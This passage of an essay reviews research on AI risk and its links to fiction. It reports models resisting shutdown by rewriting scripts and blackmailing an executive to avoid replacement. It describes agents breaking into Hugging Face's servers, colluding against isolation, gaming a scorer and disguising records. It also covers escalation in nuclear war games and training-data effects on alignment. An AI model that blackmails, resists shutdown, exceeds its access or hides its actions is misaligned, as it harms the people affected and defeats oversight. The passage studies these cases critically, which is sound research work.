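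The US Senate's armed services committee has tried to have both speed and control. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's defence bill of June 2026 stresses human judgement but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The evidence on delegation shows a tendency in conventional war to give machines more of the work that leads up to a decision. Governments say they reject delegating a nuclear launch entirely to machines.

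### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises, which would matter if leaders took advice from AI in a real one. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

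The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options, described in words without numbers, that ran from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne also gave nuclear moves a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally turning into a move one to three steps higher, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

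At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a full strategic attack. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose very aggressive moves that stopped short of all-out war, and the accident rule turned them into it. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had described its attack as "strictly limited to military targets".

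GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline, and was so restrained in them that it lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used these weapons every time and won six out of eight. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look much more peaceful than it was.

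Payne's scoring encouraged escalation, which makes his most striking numbers weaker evidence. The side that took the more aggressive action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, so escalating could help a model win. The WOPR's scoring in *WarGames* had the same problem. Games with a deadline also ended on the last turn, so a model that used nuclear weapons on that turn faced no later consequences. And because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

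Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern, and that newer models may behave differently. No people played his game, so it cannot show whether the models were more warlike than human leaders would have been. He describes an earlier study, from 2024, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a crisis between the United States and China to both language models and national security experts, and found the models significantly more aggressive. A newer test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), also covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

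These studies suggest that language models tend to escalate in games. Payne says that nobody proposes letting them make nuclear decisions, and his results give governments a good reason not to. The results are also a reason to be careful with AI advisers, because a tired president might follow an AI's recommendation even if they would never have let a machine carry it out.

### Blackmail at an invented company

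Skynet attacks when people try to unplug it, and in 2025 researchers began to test whether real models would do anything similar. In June, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*. Researchers gave a model control of an invented company's email and told it to advance American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

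Anthropic tested 16 models in a scenario where an executive who was having an affair planned to replace the model. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Models from every major developer it tested did something harmful in at least some trials. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it. In a more extreme version of the scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

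The researchers also varied the model's reasons for acting, which helps to separate a wrong goal from rebellion. In some trials, the company had changed direction, so its plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Given this conflict, models sometimes leaked secret documents even when nobody planned to replace them. That fits a wrong goal, since the models were pursuing the goal in their instructions after the company had abandoned it.

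In other trials, the replacement would have pursued the same goal, so the old model had no instrumental reason to stay switched on. Some models resorted to blackmail anyway. This looks more like Skynet's reaction, but it does not show that the models were afraid. They learned from human writing, in which characters who face death usually fight back, and they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story.

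Critics objected mainly that the scenario was contrived, because an inbox containing a deadline, a secret and a man with something to lose made blackmail an obvious move. Anthropic conceded that it had closed off gentler options and placed the important facts close together. The 96 per cent figure therefore describes one carefully built situation, and there is no reason to expect a similar rate in an ordinary office. Anthropic also said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use, according to the version of its text that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces as survey material.

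Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of trials where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with about 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. If the models had been playing along with an obvious test, they should have blackmailed more often when they recognised it as one. A model's written reasoning is not a perfect guide to what drives its behaviour, but this result makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting and suggests that tests could underestimate the problem.

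### Working on after an order to stop

Palisade Research, a non-profit in California, ran a simpler experiment with a much less elaborate scenario. It gave models a series of easy mathematics problems. Partway through, the models received a message saying that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it kept answering problems anyway, usually by disabling or rewriting the script.

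In the first tests Palisade published, in May 2025, it instructed the models to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. A longer study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later that year covered 13 models, and in the worst case a model sabotaged the shutdown 97 per cent of the time.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear. Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. When the two researchers added an instruction that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the models they tested stopped resisting. On this account, a model that disabled the script did so to complete its task, having misjudged which instruction took priority.

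Schlatter and colleagues then tried clearer instructions, which generally reduced resistance to shutdown. Some models still resisted, so ambiguity explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. The models were also more likely to resist when the wording evoked self-preservation. Oddly, they obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers put standing instructions.

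*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how much such results show. It accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but separates this from the claim that future systems would resist when doing so would be catastrophic. Palisade's experiment supports only the first claim. The paper also argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

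That criticism is partly fair, since most of the models usually let themselves be switched off. But Omohundro's chess robot was only a prediction in 2008, and some real systems have now disabled an off switch to finish school-level mathematics tasks, where they had very little to gain. The tests show this tendency in some models under particular instructions, and the wrong-goal explanation fits most of the results. They have not shown resentment or fear in any model, so there is very little evidence for the kind of rebellion seen in the *Terminator* films.

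### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This happened during a test of how well the agents could exploit known weaknesses in software.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from a research group called Redwood. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had got in touch with each other although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. (Press reports sometimes gave larger numbers. Axios' *AI's agent containment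 problem is getting harder* (2026) wrote of "thousands" of agents.)

The trouble began when the test's designers included some impossible tasks by mistake. Agents that received these tasks started to look for ways to cheat. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had reached their answers. They broke into Hugging Face, which held data that they hoped would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues judged that this was the main motive for the attack, more than stealing answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents expected.

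Of the five causes, a wrong goal fits best. OpenAI wanted to find out what the agents could do, but the agents were trying to get a passing score. They acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task and carried it out anyway. Malfunction also contributed, because the test contained broken tasks and the barriers between agents failed. Repairing the test would have removed the occasion for cheating, but not the agents' willingness to cheat.

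The old fear of rebellion fits this evidence poorly. To help the other agents, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, which a machine bent on its own survival would not have done. The agents also tried to disguise parts of their records, but in the cases that the investigators examined, the aim they wrote down was to fool the automatic scorer rather than to plot against people.

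The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say the text notes any important omission. They did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, so it is unclear whether OpenAI rewarded the wrong thing, or rewarded the right thing and still got agents with a different goal.

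The attack did actual harm, though little compared with what people feared in the 1980s. It also gives some support to Rohin Shah's view that survivable failures will come before fatal ones. But in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal view, and it is hard to see how anyone could know. Two months later, when Sisson made a proposal about autonomous systems that exceed their instructions and attack a nuclear command network, there was already a recent example of a similar failure. If the servers had belonged to a foreign military, its officers would have had to work out very quickly whether somebody had ordered the attack.

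### Losing influence by degrees

Machines could displace people without attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future through many small changes, none of which looks like a takeover. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so an institution that treats these people too badly stops working.

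AI could remove that dependence a little at a time. Suppose that a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and the rest from companies, and that machines then take over nine-tenths of the paid work. If total revenue stays the same, the share from wages falls to

60 × 0.1 = 6 per cent.

If machines replaced workers, the government would have much more reason to please the owners of the machines than the people who used to do the work. The owners could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for everyone else to reverse the change. Each company that replaced a worker would have had a sensible reason to do so, and a company that refused might lose its customers to a competitor that used machines.

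Drexler and Moravec had already described parts of this process. Kulveit and colleagues add an account of how losses of human influence in one part of society speed up losses in another. They also say that the process does not need any single great advance in AI, and their account involves neither Good's intelligence explosion nor a power-seeking machine. They count the result as an existential catastrophe because people might never regain their influence and might not survive once they were no longer needed.

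*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios describe society's decline in detail but assume that AI will keep improving throughout. A war, a shortage of money or a hard technical problem could stop this progress, and so could the social disruption that the scenarios predict. People who lost their jobs and influence would have strong reasons to slow AI development while they still had votes.

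The objection shows that the outcome is not inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, since they propose ways to prevent it. How much more the objection shows depends on how much AI would have to improve before it could replace most workers. If that would take decades of further progress, an interruption might well save people's position. But if modest improvements would be enough, companies could go on replacing people for years after the technology had stopped advancing.

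The military use of AI illustrates the argument on a small scale, because officers who approve 100 machine-made targets a day keep their authority but have less influence over the result. This is far from evidence that a whole society is going the same way. The possibility of permanent disempowerment rests on reasoning about incentives, and nobody can test it on a small scale the way Palisade tested an off switch. Kulveit and colleagues ask for more research and data collection, which seems right, since such a change could go a long way before anyone agreed on how to measure it.

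## How have the stories affected later opinion, argument and AI systems?

Films such as *The Terminator* may have influenced what the public thinks about AI and how experts argue about it. They may also have influenced AI systems, since language models are trained on text that includes film plots, reviews and science fiction. Researchers have measured parts of this, but few of their studies can separate the effect of a film from that of everything else people have read about AI or models have been trained on.

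### Thirty years of newspaper articles

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They searched for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and found just over 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and concerns on a list it expressed.

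Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Coverage of AI shrank after the crash of the late 1980s, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose sharply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned worry about losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period.

The workers found only 231 mentions in 30 years, or fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles could change the trend. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on articles about military AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. Requiring two workers to mark it removed those errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. As a further check, they trained a program on the newspaper paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts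 from 2010 to 2015, where it found a similar rise.

Articles about AI were most closely associated with science fiction in the early 1990s, around the time of *Terminator 2*, but the worry grew most about 20 years later. This timing fits poorly with the idea that the films of the 1980s caused this worry. The examples that Fast and Horvitz give from the later years are news stories. One, from 2009, is about computer scientists debating whether to limit their own research, a debate that Horvitz had helped to lead. Another, from 2015, is about the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

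Fast and Horvitz used examples from films to define loss of control. They cited Skynet and *Ex Machina*, a 2015 film about a robot that escapes from its maker. If the workers labelling articles had those examples in mind, they may have missed articles about people losing control slowly, with no robot involved.

### What people say when somebody asks them

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain in the late 2010s about such stories, giving them eight short predictions about AI, four meant to be hopeful and four frightening. They called one "Uprising", though its wording was mild: AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". Of those surveyed, 44 per cent had come across the idea, 45 per cent were concerned about it and 7 per cent were excited. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent thought it unlikely.

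Mass unemployment and dependence on machines worried slightly more people, at 51 per cent. The "Uprising" figures are also weak evidence that people expected robot revolts in particular, because someone who expected Moravec's peaceful succession could have given the same answers as someone who expected Skynet.

Before showing participants the predictions, Cave and colleagues asked them to describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, and some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator*, and six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy who wants his mother's love, perhaps because the question contained its title.

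British tabloids often illustrate even harmless news about AI with a picture of the Terminator, so Cave and colleagues expected poorer and less educated people to know the "Uprising" idea well. But 39 per cent of them knew it, compared with 47 per cent of better-off people. This is weak evidence against the pictures having a simple effect, since the survey did not ask what anyone read or watched.

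Newer surveys ask more about work, trust and regulation than about extinction. In November 2024 the research organisation NatCen asked British adults about specific uses of AI, such as policing and health care (*How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*). It did this for two institutes, one of which, the Ada Lovelace Institute, complains in *How do people feel about AI* (2025) that most research treats AI as a single thing. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 72 per cent of the 3,513 people surveyed wanted regulation, up from 62 per cent in 2022. In another poll, the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 39 per cent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity.

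In a 2016 British Science Association survey, 36 per cent of people thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). These figures don't show whether fear has risen or fallen, because each survey asked a different question.

The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* asked the same questions in different years and found that as more people used chatbots and understood AI, more also expected it to do society net harm. If people feared AI mainly because they knew it only from films, using chatbots should have reassured them. But the alarming news they read about chatbots in those years could have offset that reassurance, so the finding doesn't rule out an effect of films.

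People who already worry about machines may seek out films about them, and film-makers choose subjects that already worry people. To show that films cause fear, a researcher would therefore have to compare similar people who had and had not seen them, ideally by choosing at random who watched. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* describes an experiment closer to this, in which participants answered questions before and after reading passages that described AI in more or less human terms. The wording had little or no immediate effect on their views. But 40 years of films about killer robots is far more exposure than one short passage, and the effects of repeated exposure could add up.

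### Terminators at the Pentagon

American defence officials use the films to explain their worries. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum", asking how anyone will know what is in the mind of a machine with AI that can kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

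Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that comparing military AI to the Terminator hides what armies are doing with it. They use it to sort data, analyse intelligence and suggest targets, none of which looks like a Terminator. For example, the company Palantir had said that its software was helping to choose targets in Ukraine. Reynolds also thinks the comparison encourages an arms race, because nobody wants to be the only side in a war without Terminators.

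He was right about where AI would soon matter, as its use in choosing targets in Gaza and Iran showed. It is less clear that the films distracted the officials themselves. Work set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI, in 2017, the year after his remark. Its first director, General John Shanahan, later told Congress that people needed to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction". If the references distracted anyone from military AI, it was probably the public.

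Work's question was also a good one, and *The Terminator* barely addresses it. He worried that competition for speed would push armies to delegate decisions to machines that make them badly. The film is mostly about a highly capable machine, so a listener who pictured it would probably have missed his point.

### Are the warnings only retold stories?

Some critics say that the serious warnings are old stories in technical language. In *Waiting for Skynet*, a 2018 CSIS essay, the technology analyst James Lewis complains that Skynet's plot has gone from "enjoyable kitsch" to a matter of serious debate. He thinks fear of AI reflects a more general unease, because digital technology is weakening people's trust in institutions much as the printing press did. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the confusion might arise from the word "autonomous",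 which engineers use for a machine that runs without direct human control, but philosophers and novelists use for a being that chooses its own rules. A reader who mixes up the two meanings can think a report about a self-driving car describes a machine with a will of its own.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci traced the ideas in books by Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers to ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both sets of texts describe a flawed world that is about to end, followed by a perfect one in which the saved have new and better bodies. For the AI writers, the flaw is biology and the new body is a machine. Geraci wrote mostly about their hopes, but the same pattern fits the warnings if the world ends and nobody is saved.

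Together, these observations make a serious argument that people's belief in a machine apocalypse may be no evidence that one is coming. People predicted that machines would take over before computers existed, and they have kept predicting it while the explanation changed from evolution to revolt and then to badly chosen goals. Forecasters such as Moravec postponed the date when the takeover didn't happen. Several of the scientists who gave the warnings also wrote science fiction or advised film-makers. Because the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed, it may not depend on those reasons, and people might believe it whether or not it was true.

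The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which "atomic bombs" destroy the world's cities, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The novel was one of the sources of his idea, but anyone who dismissed the idea as science fiction for that reason would have been wrong about the bomb.

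A small calculation shows how much the critics' argument can prove. Suppose that somebody gives AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance before hearing any warnings. Suppose also that writers and scientists would issue warnings with a probability of 95 per cent if the danger were real and 90 per cent if it were not, because the story is so appealing. (All three figures are invented.) After hearing the warnings, the person should put the chance at

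(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.105,

or 10.5 per cent. The warnings have added almost nothing, as the critics say. But the chance has not fallen below 10 per cent either, since an unreliable warning of danger is not evidence of safety. To lower it, a critic has to find a fault in the argument itself, for instance in the step from wanting power to taking it.

Lewis does offer one such argument, that people write algorithms and will decide what the algorithms do. This is close to Samuel's reply to Wiener, and it is less convincing for a trained neural network, whose makers do not write its rules. Spiegel claims that people overestimate the chance of extinction and underestimate harms that algorithms already do, such as ending privacy and spreading faked videos. This claim also does not depend on where the stories came from. It may be true, but she would need evidence about both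 risks to show it, and public attention is a poor guide to either.

The critics have a stronger case about attention. A sudden revolt makes a better headline than a slow loss of influence or, as the coverage of Wiener's lecture showed, a badly chosen goal. Fiction can also influence which questions researchers ask. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) takes its question from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), which explains why HAL killed the crew in the earlier story. HAL had orders both to report information accurately and to hide the purpose of the mission, and it would no longer need to lie if the crew were dead. The paper's hypothesis, which is reasonable to test, is that developers create a similar conflict in language models by rewarding them both for pleasing users and for suspecting them.

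### Do stories about hostile AI make models hostile?

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and some of that text describes AI systems that lie or fight back. When somebody tells the model that it is an AI, it might predict that an AI would behave this way, and so lie or fight back itself. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of how training text about AI affects a model. It compared four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), whose training differed only in the text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most material about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, including news articles,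 research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI characters in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. One question was whether an AI designing its successor would make it loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. Some questions were about situations covered in the invented documents, and the rest came from a textbook that the researchers had held back. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful answer.

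| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about badly behaved AI affected the model much less than documents about well-behaved AI. Random guessing would produce the harmful answer half the time, and the documents about bad behavior moved the model only from slightly better than guessing to about the same as guessing. They had no effect on the held-back questions. The filter had a larger effect, but it removed general discussion of AI as well as text about evil robots like HAL, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the robots.

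Tice and colleagues next trained all four models in the same way to be helpful and safe assistants. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful answer 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour, which made that behaviour easier to train away. The researchers acknowledge that their models were far less capable than the leading ones, that they lacked the resources to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance, and that choosing between two answers is not the same as doing something harmful.

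OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to its product o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training. On Tice's questions, the first copy did best and the second worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller than in Tice's results. In conversations, the first two copies did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models had to carry out tasks, OpenAI found no significant difference overall.

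These results suggest that such documents mainly change how a model answers questions like the ones they discuss. The results don't rule out a wider effect from ordinary fiction, which appears throughout pretraining in much greater quantities.

Anthropic thinks stories about AI influenced its own models. In its tests, Claude blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic later said in a public post that the original source of this behaviour was internet text portraying AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). The research behind the post is more cautious. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had not covered tasks where Claude acted by itself. The researchers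 think that, without guidance for such a task, Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in a story would do. They think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

They had two main reasons. First, in a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if its training applied to a character called Claude and not to AIs in general. Second, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent when they trained it on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs, although the stories were not about blackmail.

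The second reason is weaker than it looks. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories had never harmed it, just as aspirin cures headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without the science fiction to see whether it would still resort to blackmail. They found that reasons mattered as well as stories. About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced harmful choices only from 22 to 15 per cent, but examples that also included the AI's reasoning about its values reduced them to about 3 per cent.

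The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters far more than anything a model reads in pretraining. The project has an interest in the question, because critics say its published scenarios of AI takeover give models the idea of taking over. But the article describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats at tasks. Claude then cheated more, but simple further training removed most of the effect. Anthropic's later account of the blackmail shows, however, that further training can only correct behaviour in the kinds of situation it covers.

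Stories about people may influence AI models more than stories about robots do, if the results of two studies hold up. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on 6,000 stories about human beings took on traits of the characters who most resembled a helpful assistant. *Social Priors* (2026) found that a model became more antisocial after training on text about people who use AI for antisocial ends. Training the same model on Tice's documents about badly behaved AI did not have that effect.

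The AI Futures Project adds that asking everyone to stop writing about dangerous AI would be hopeless, but that companies can choose what they train their models on. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give some support to this approach in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual safety training, and found that two models with identical safety training could end up with different values depending on those documents.
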